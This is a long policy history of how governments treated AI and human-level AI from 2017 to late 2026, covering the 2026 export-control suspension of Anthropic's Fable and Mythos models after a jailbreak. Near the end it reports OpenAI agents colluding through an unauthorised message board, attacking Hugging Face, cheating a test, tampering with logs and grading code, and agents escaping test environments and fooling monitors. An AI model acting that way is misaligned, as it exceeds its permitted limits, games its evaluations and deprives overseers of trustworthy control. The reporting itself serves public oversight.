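The Pentagon's research office told JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, that the country needed to develop the science of general machine intelligence. It asked whether researchers had made the necessary breakthroughs. In *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), JASON answered that researchers had not. It saw a revolution in AI but "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI". It added that most computer scientists found claims of an existential threat "at best uninformed", and that the Pentagon's spending on AGI "should be modest".

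Well-informed people had briefed JASON, including Peter Norvig of Google and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who was already warning in public that people might lose control of advanced AI. The list of speakers included nobody from OpenAI or DeepMind, the Google laboratory that was openly trying to build general AI.

The scientists recognised the importance of deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, and called it "nothing short of revolutionary". They also saw that only large organisations with many processors could do the most advanced research. This need for processors is why chips later became a chokepoint.

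They mistakenly treated AGI as a small, separate field that deep learning would affect only modestly. They had good reason to be cautious. In 1997 a newspaper predicted that a computer would beat a champion at Go only when AI was approaching human intelligence, but DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one in 2016 with methods that could do little else.

JASON nearly identified how it could be wrong. It noted that no machine could tell from a photograph of a street musician whether a passer-by was about to leave a tip. But it thought a large enough collection of data on human activities might one day let deep learning address the question. Companies later trained models on much of the internet's text and images, and those models could address such questions.

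JASON also associated AGI with the ability to set its own goals. A program does not need its own goals to do an engineer's work, so this definition drew attention away from the ability to do such work, which would matter most to an army or an economy.

Outsiders found the conclusion reassuring. The Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project veterans founded in 1945, told its readers that sentient machines were "still somewhere far over the horizon" and might always be fiction.

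### AI as a strategic technology, 2017–2022

Other officials already took AI seriously without expecting it to match people. In July 2017 Greg Allen and Taniel Chan of Harvard published a study for Jason Matheny, the director of IARPA, who had once worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. They thought future AI could transform national security "on a par with nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers, and biotech". Nextgov's *Now Is the Time to Think About How Artificial Intelligence Will Change War* (2017) reports Allen's statement that the White House had yet to address the military side of AI, and notes that AI was still good only at very specific tasks.

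Allen and Chan were right that AI would matter to armies well before it could do everything a person can. Their study also supports the LessWrong participant's guess about IARPA. But IARPA only funds research, so its director could understand the technology well without being able to regulate it.

China published its national AI plan the same month. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council says, "AI is a strategic technology that will lead in the future". It wanted China to gain a first-mover advantage and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its targets for the core industry were 150 billion yuan in 2020 and more than a trillion by 2030.

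The plan listed advanced chips among China's weaknesses, five years before the United States restricted their export to China. Its goals were mostly industrial. It spread basic research over eight areas, from swarm intelligence to quantum computing, so the planners had evidently not guessed which method would succeed. The closest they came to mentioning human-level AI was a hope that people and machines working together could "approach or exceed human intelligence levels" in learning and reflection.

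Chinese officials were also following the lead of Chinese companies. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) point out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that the country's technology firms had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

Russia shows why it is risky to rely on what leaders say about AI. In 2017, Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world" (Center for a New American Security, 2018). Neither the White House nor China's State Council had made so strong a claim, but Russia never produced a leading AI company.

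In 2018 the US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, with Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, as vice chair. In their 2021 *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they told Congress and the president that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They recommended $40 billion for research and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, and expected the government eventually to spend hundreds of billions.

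Schmidt and Work feared disinformation, cyberattacks, armed drones and US dependence on a chip plant 110 miles from China. They also expected that only a few big companies and powerful states could afford the largest breakthroughs. Their letter does not mention human-level AI. It quotes Henry Kissinger's remark that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know the least, and that by the time they understand a problem, it is often too late. This is a good argument for acting before experts agree, but Schmidt and Work applied it only to the AI they could already see.

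In August 2022 Congress approved about $52 billion for the American chip industry, and the export controls on AI chips followed in October. So the United States was treating AI as strategically important before ChatGPT was released.

### ChatGPT and the reporting rule

After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, officials could try a capable AI model themselves. They also heard new warnings from people whose opinions they respected. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. The same month the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the US Senate to require licensing of the most capable models.

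Britain was the first country to set up a public body to test frontier models. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023, and his government put £100 million into a task force that became the AI Safety Institute in November. At a summit at Bletchley Park that month, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The institute depended on companies to let it test their models, and it could not stop a release.

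President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 went further by making disclosure compulsory under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 calculations had to tell the government that they were doing so, who would hold the model's weights, how they would protect the weights from theft, and what safety tests had found.

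A cluster of 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their top speed, would need almost four months to do 10^26 calculations. Few models, if any, crossed this threshold while the order was in force. The threshold was also a poor guide to ability, since DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations, a thirtieth of the threshold, and V3 was close to the best American models of its time.

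The order did not limit what anyone could build or sell. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finished it. President Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. His officials considered AI important but thought regulation would slow American companies in a race with China.

The State Department had meanwhile commissioned a much more alarming report, according to a *Time* article that OODA Loop relayed in March 2024. The report's three authors had worked for more than a year and consulted over 200 people. They thought advanced AI could destabilise the world in ways "reminiscent of the introduction of nuclear weapons". Commissioning the report didn't mean the government agreed with it, and neither Biden nor Trump adopted the strict controls the authors wanted.

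The clearest sign that people close to President Biden believed human-level AI was coming came after they had left government. In March 2025 Ben Buchanan, Biden's former adviser on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein that systems that could fairly be called that would quite likely arrive during Trump's presidency.

### Calls for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China put human-level AI first among its recommendations. According to MeriTalk, the commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, which it described as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain.

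The commissioners had something less centralised in mind than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests. They told Axios (2025) that they had mostly left the details to the executive branch, and that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme were "all contracts with industry". Companies such as DuPont did build and run the bomb plants, but the Army owned the plants and everything they produced, and it decided who could know what.

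Some of the people who had advised the government in 2021 also changed their emphasis. Schmidt had founded a private body, the Special Competitive Studies Project, to continue his commission's work. Its memo *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025) urges the president to organise "moonshot" programmes and win the AGI competition with China. Less than four years earlier, Schmidt had warned in his letter about a race in AI without mentioning AGI.

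The Trump administration did not start such a project in 2025. It welcomed Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion of private money on data centres. In July the Pentagon offered four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. In November Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he called "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The mission directs the Department of Energy to speed up science by combining its laboratories' data and supercomputers with AI, but leaves the race to build human-level AI to private companies.

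Officials were also still unsure what to watch for. In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists brought experts to the US Capitol to discuss which warning signs might show that AI was becoming more general and autonomous (*Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk*, 2026). The White House had asked researchers much the same question nine years earlier. The federation had changed its mind since 2017.

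### Were officials late?

Officials took human-level AI seriously later than the people who built the technology, but not much later than the average AI researcher. Katja Grace and her colleagues asked researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is harder than human-level AI because it includes physical work. In 2016 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061, and a 2022 survey, finished before ChatGPT was released, moved the date only to 2059. The 2023 survey brought it forward twelve years to 2047, at the same time as governments were reacting.

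But the average forecast hid a lot of uncertainty, and officials ignored most of it. The council cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which half the researchers thought human-level AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040, which is hard to reconcile with "very unlikely" by 2036. Some of those respondents came from conferences on general AI and may have been unusually optimistic, but even in Grace's broader 2016 survey the forecast was a ten per cent chance by 2025. The White House dismissed a small chance of something very important, as Fermi had at first in 1939.

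A minority had been much closer. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had said publicly since at least 2011 that he expected human-level AI in about 2028. OpenAI announced in 2018 that it meant to build AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Governments could learn this from public statements, without using spies or drawing inferences from missing papers. In January 2020 OpenAI also published evidence that language models improve predictably with more computing.

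But officials had no equivalent of the MAUD report. OpenAI's results let a company calculate how well a bigger model would predict text, but nobody could say how good those predictions had to be before the model could do an engineer's job. In 2016, a skeptic could reasonably have thought the founders were exaggerating to attract investors and staff.

The answer also depends on whether the question is about AI in general or human-level AI, because officials recognised AI as a strategic technology years before they took human-level AI seriously.

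| Step | AI in general | Human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Officials hear of it | Decades before 2016 | By 2016 at the latest |
| Officials with power judge it important | 2017 in China, by 2022 in the United States | 2023–2024, and only some of them |
| The state funds or restricts it | Chip controls in October 2022 | American reporting rule in October 2023 |
| The action keeps others out | Partly | No, since it only required reports |

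The dates for human-level AI are less certain because the reporting rule also dealt with ordinary misuse of powerful models. Someone could sign it because they feared cyberattacks and biological weapons, without expecting AI to match people.

The notice lag for human-level AI was about 11 months counting from ChatGPT, or almost three and a half years counting from GPT-3. GPT-3 is the better starting point because it gave experts public evidence that one method could learn many kinds of intellectual work, while ChatGPT mainly made a similar model easy for everyone to use.

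## The American suspension of two Claude models in June 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration went much further than Biden's reporting rule. Its order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models from all customers worldwide. The restriction lasted 18 days. Officials cited hacking, not human-level AI, as the reason.

### Mythos and the executive order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software, even in programs that experts had been checking for decades. It could also combine several flaws into a working attack by itself. Anthropic thought it too dangerous to release to the public. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company first gave it to 12 American technology and financial companies so that they could repair their software before attackers found the same flaws. After consulting security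 agencies, Anthropic added about 40 more companies to this programme, Project Glasswing.

Foreign governments and businesses wanted Mythos too. Anthropic sent officials a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and they approved it. Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic cut off that company's access when officials asked. The White House says it threatened export controls over the matter, but a source close to Anthropic told Axios that Anthropic acted without any such threat (*They screwed us*, 2026). By early June the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls.

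The administration was also arguing about how much to regulate AI. Trump cancelled the first signing of an executive order because he did not want to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. He signed a very similar one on 2 June. According to the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, one major change from the leaked draft was that the government would get models 30 days early instead of 90.

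Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA would use the test to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a company could ask whether its model qualified, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order stated that these provisions did not authorise mandatory licensing for developing or releasing a model.

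The test covered only hacking, so a model that could do most of an engineer's or a lawyer's work but was poor at breaking into computers would not have qualified.

### Release and withdrawal

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went only to a few Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was the same model with stronger safeguards, and anybody could use it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that smaller AI programs called classifiers watched each conversation and blocked requests that looked like help with hacking. The company deliberately made them block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would usually get only harmless help.

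Officials knew the release was coming. Anthropic says that the government had helped test Fable's safeguards and explicitly approved its release. Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who said that officials had called the release the first test case for the new order. But the framework was not due until August, so nobody had agreed what would count as passing.

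Within two days, Amazon researchers found a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable's safeguards, that got the model to identify software flaws, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because hackers might use it against banks. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

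The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Americans could still use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had shut off both for everybody.

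### The legal tool

The Bureau of Industry and Security normally sets export controls by publishing rules, but it can also privately tell a single company by letter that a particular export now requires a licence. Such an "is informed" letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the bureau has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but they had never covered every foreigner in the world.

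According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two legal grounds, a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation on exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The second ground is hard to reconcile with an order that also covered Canadians and Britons.

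Lutnick also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau had advised companies that letting foreign customers use software online was not an export, as long as the customers did not receive the underlying technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the bureau did not already have that power.

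Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is also sceptical. A Fable user gets answers but never sees the model's weights or code. The essay compares this with receiving a compiled program. A company may give a compiled program to a foreigner inside the United States without making a "deemed" export, even though a skilled engineer could partly reconstruct the source code from it. The government might reply that a rival could collect enough of Fable's answers to train a competing model, so access does give some of the technology away. Alan Rozenshtein, writing in Lawfare before the letter became public, thought there was at least a "facially plausible" legal framework for the order.

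Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which left the company with much less to ask the court for.

The bureau has not clarified its powers over models since then. Its November chip rule dropped the Biden administration's control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight. To restrict another model, officials would probably have to send another letter or write a new rule.

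### What each side said about the jailbreak

According to the government, Anthropic refused to cooperate. David Sacks, formerly the administration's chief adviser on AI, wrote that officials had warned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and that Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, as Tom's Hardware reported in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

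A source close to Anthropic said that officials gave no details on their first call and only asked the company to take Fable down. An official told Fox Business that the company had said Amodei could not be reached because he was at a wellness retreat. The source denied that there was a retreat and said Anthropic executives were talking to the White House within 15 minutes.

Outsiders can compare the two sides' technical claims, though they cannot determine who said what on the telephone. Administration officials said that the jailbreak gave access to all the hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Anthropic, 2026), the company said it had seen the jailbreak find only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. It later acknowledged that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

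Anthropic then gave weaker models the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tried, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code. According to Anthropic, government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the department that had sent the letter, tested Fable's safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

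Anthropic's account of what Amazon found is more convincing than the officials' account. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the jailbreak look harmless, but it named the models it had tested, and officials published no evidence that contradicted it.

Officials could still reasonably have worried about what somebody else might find. Fable and Mythos 5 shared the same underlying model, and researchers had got past some of Fable's safeguards within two days. A minor failure could be a warning of a serious one. But nobody knows how to build a model that cannot be jailbroken, so acting on this worry would keep every model as capable as Fable off the market.

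### How the government lifted the controls

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government knew who would be using it.

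On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, and both models were available again the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it interrupted ordinary programming work more often. The company promised to give officials early access to its most important new models, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to supply computing power for government tests. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its promises, according to Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman.

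Officials first demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak, and some reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could get past. They settled for a fix to one technique and a promise of more access to future models. The access may be more useful than the fix to a government trying to keep track of AI.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

That month, two White House offices also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners before the company had released the model to anyone. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the strongest version was competitive with the April Mythos model on one hacking test while producing about a third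 as much text.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group on 26 June. It sent the names of customers to officials, who gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The company said publicly that this should not become the normal way to release models. On 8 July the government cleared a general launch.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
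|---|---|---|
| When the government intervened | Three days after release | Before release |
| How | A letter that threatened penalties | A request |
| Who could use the model at first | No customers | Approved customers |
| How long the restriction lasted | 18 days | 12 days |

OpenAI had begun discussing the release with officials before Anthropic shut off its models, so it might have agreed anyway. But by 26 June it knew what could happen to a company that officials found uncooperative. The government got nearly the same result as with Anthropic without having to defend a legal theory in court. The Atomic Energy Commission had done something similar in the 1960s, when it asked four companies to stop their centrifuge research.

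### The secret framework

The administration finished the framework by 3 August, but an official gave CBS News no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Outsiders know about it mainly from leaks. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report that officials review closed models in secure environments and exempt open-source ones. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that officials review only American developers' top models.

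If the leaks are right, the framework leaves out open-weight models, which would be the hardest to recall. Anthropic could turn off Fable, but nobody can take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Officials may have thought the omission acceptable because the best open-weight models were some months behind.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework. In September the government released 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* by the AI critic Marcus (2026). Two months later the government declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement with the nonprofit, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic facts the public still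 does not know, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments.

One argument for keeping the hacking test secret is that a hostile government could learn from it what the NSA considers dangerous. That is a weaker reason for hiding who makes the decision or how a company can appeal. Semafor's columnist thinks there is not much to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. He sees the framework mainly as a way for the government to learn early what is coming, which would help it both attack and defend computer systems.

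Companies have continued to take part. In September OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". On 3 December officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had all signed a separate AI accord with the administration. According to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year to monitor their models' safety. They also aim to have board committees check by 31 January 2027 whether they are complying with the accord.

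### Was the order justified?

Few of the critics oppose all government power to stop a release. Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a clear process set out in law. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, strongly opposes how the administration acted but concedes that the order against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same.

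They object mostly to the lack of rules. Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump signed an order disclaiming any mandatory licence. Between the order and the letter, a commentator in Just Security wrote that courts would quickly stop officials from requiring a licence without a statute. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the "voluntary" programme was a compulsory approval system from the start, and that the treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI proved it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst kind of licensing, because officials acted after the release and had set no threshold in advance.

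The letter did not technically break the executive order, because the disclaimer applied only to the section on frontier models and another section left every department's existing legal powers intact. But a programme is hard to call voluntary when officials threaten companies that stay out of it, and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, came close to making such a threat in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they did not follow the order's process. He also said that the letter had not needed approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences.

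Others suspected retaliation. The Pentagon had wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never applied to an American business, and the administration told all federal agencies to stop using its models. The Cato Institute argues that if officials thought such restrictions were legal and necessary, they should have applied them to other companies' models too.

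Judges have disagreed about the Pentagon's action. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reports that in August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law.

A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the June letter. Several facts support the official's account. The NSA wanted controls before Amazon found the jailbreak, officials had approved most of the organisations that received Mythos, and they restricted a similar OpenAI model two weeks later. If officials had wanted to ruin Anthropic, they would probably not have lifted the controls after 18 days.

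Officials' bad relationship with Anthropic probably still affected how they acted. One told Axios, "They screwed us," and a person familiar with the administration's thinking said the solution might just be a better attitude. Officials made a request of OpenAI but gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline. In October the Pentagon official Emil Michael said that export controls could keep AI companies in line and that Anthropic would not return to the Pentagon (Stan 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). A company could fairly conclude that it needs to stay on good terms with the administration as well as make its models safe.

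### Could the restriction have lasted?

The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only when there is a physical chokepoint. The encryption program PGP supports this claim. The argument is weaker for Fable, because customers used it on computers that Anthropic and a few cloud companies controlled, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide in less than five hours.

But restricting one company's model does not stop others from developing similar ones. OpenAI had one ready within two weeks, and officials had to restrict that too. They would have had to do the same each time another American company caught up, and they had no comparable power over Chinese developers. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

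A short delay can still help if defenders use it to repair their software, which was the purpose of Glasswing. The June letter hindered this work because the Glasswing partners also lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, even though Amazon's report was about Fable. They presumably had to go back to the April model.

The government restricted the release of the models but left most research unrestricted, so Anthropic could continue training their successors. The main exception was that the letter barred the company's foreign employees from using either model. If the government had kept that restriction in place, it might have slowed Anthropic's research more than the loss of customers did.

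Officials reacted quickly by the standards of earlier cases. The executive order came less than two months after the announcement of Mythos, while Biden's reporting rule came 11 months after ChatGPT. But companies had told officials nearly everything they needed to know. Anthropic told them about Mythos, Amazon told them about the jailbreak, and OpenAI showed them GPT-5.6 before its release. Kessler said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, but it can only test a model it knows about and can use. If Anthropic had kept Mythos for its own research and told nobody, officials would have needed some other way to find out.

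## What governments can see inside AI companies and rival states

By the end of October 2026, Anthropic had three models that were better than any it had released, and its researchers were using them to develop the next ones. A government that tested only models about to be released would not have seen this work, though Shulman and Armstrong thought this kind of progress could put one country far ahead within months.

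### Faster research at Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks measuring how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its findings at length. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing, staff surveys, and forecasts for a future model. It also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

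The clearest published evidence is an index that combines each model's scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training computing was not the cause. Its best guess was that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

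The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Such self-reports are weak evidence of actual productivity. When METR timed experienced programmers in 2025, it found that AI had made them 19 per cent slower, though they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster.

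Outsiders could easily have missed the change. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could have seen one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise the same trend as before. That interpretation doesn't hold once the unreleased models are included.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which is reached when AI helps the company make as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. In August 2026 the company published a risk report putting the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the private version. The public statement was true, but readers could not tell from it how close the company was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible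 that the company had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved leaned against that view.

On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. It did not say which future models it meant or how much faster it expected progress to become. A week earlier, it had admitted that it identified a past acceleration only after it had happened. A government reading the company's published reports will probably learn of an acceleration even later than the company does.

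### What governments were told

Because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, it announced in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Federal officials therefore received the news in a filing meant for investors, though Anthropic may also have told them privately.

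Government officials could read METR's conclusions but not most of the reasons for them. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The missing material included forecasts for future models and an analysis of what might slow progress, which officials would need to estimate how much time they had.

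In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He also said that policy makers find it hard to judge the pace of progress because most research happens inside the leading companies.

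His argument is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a weaker reason to keep it from a government. A British House of Commons committee asked for the full report on 27 November. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of speeding up other developers' work. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that neither reason ruled out giving the committee a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December.

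No government is publicly known to have received the unredacted report. METR works with the British government's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, but those relationships do not entitle either body to a company's secrets.

Governments depend heavily on METR here, since it has found problems with Anthropic's account more than once. In May METR (2026) judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access like that of its own risk assessors. They can publish without the company's approval, subject to narrower redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement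 to regulators placing inspectors in large banks. But Anthropic let METR in voluntarily, whereas a bank cannot ask its inspectors to leave.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the test was scored. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents developed a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

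Greenblatt and two other outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's report on the incident, published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI chose the period they were to examine, 7 to 13 July. According to The Decoder, METR has since argued that investigators need much more access than this and should be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

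An attack on another company has a victim who can notice it and complain. On 19 July, by OpenAI's account, five agents used other agents' work to run commands on the company's own research computers, change the settings of a test and retrieve private grading code. No outsider could have detected this, and officials could not assume that the company would always catch such behaviour itself. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had found that AI companies' monitoring systems caught many harmful actions but that agents could disable or fool them.

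House Democrats were questioning OpenAI and Anthropic by 10 August, four weeks after the period METR examined. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, counts 51 signatures on their letters to the two companies. They wrote to Anthropic as well because its agents had also escaped test environments and hacked other companies. The signers called for hearings. On 2 September Representative Greg Casar, who led the effort, complained that neither company had been as open as they had demanded. Democrats were in the minority in the House, so they could not issue a subpoena.

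California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit came four months after the attack, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, so California may eventually learn more than Congress did. The European Commission had asked both companies by mid-October how they contained and tested their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

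### Duties to report unreleased models

AI companies have long had considerable freedom to decide what they tell officials. In early 2023 a hacker read OpenAI employees' internal discussions about their technology. The *New York Times* reported a year later that executives told the staff but did not tell the FBI, because they thought the hacker had no connection with a foreign government, a judgment an intelligence agency might have wanted to check.

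Several laws now require some disclosure, mostly from companies training the largest models.

| Jurisdiction | What companies must tell officials | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, and serious incidents within 15 days | Companies write their own summaries, and the definition of an incident is narrow |
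| New York, from January 2027 | Safety incidents within 72 hours | The law is not yet in force |
| European Union | Within two weeks, that a model has reached 10^25 training calculations, as well as serious incidents | The law exempts much research and testing before a model goes on the market |
| United States, federal | Nothing specific to unreleased models | Early access to models is officially voluntary |

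California's law comes closest to covering research like Anthropic's, because it recognises that a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it. But it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A company could truthfully report that this risk was low even if its research had doubled in speed. The summaries are also exempt from public-records requests, which protects trade secrets but prevents outsiders from checking what companies report.

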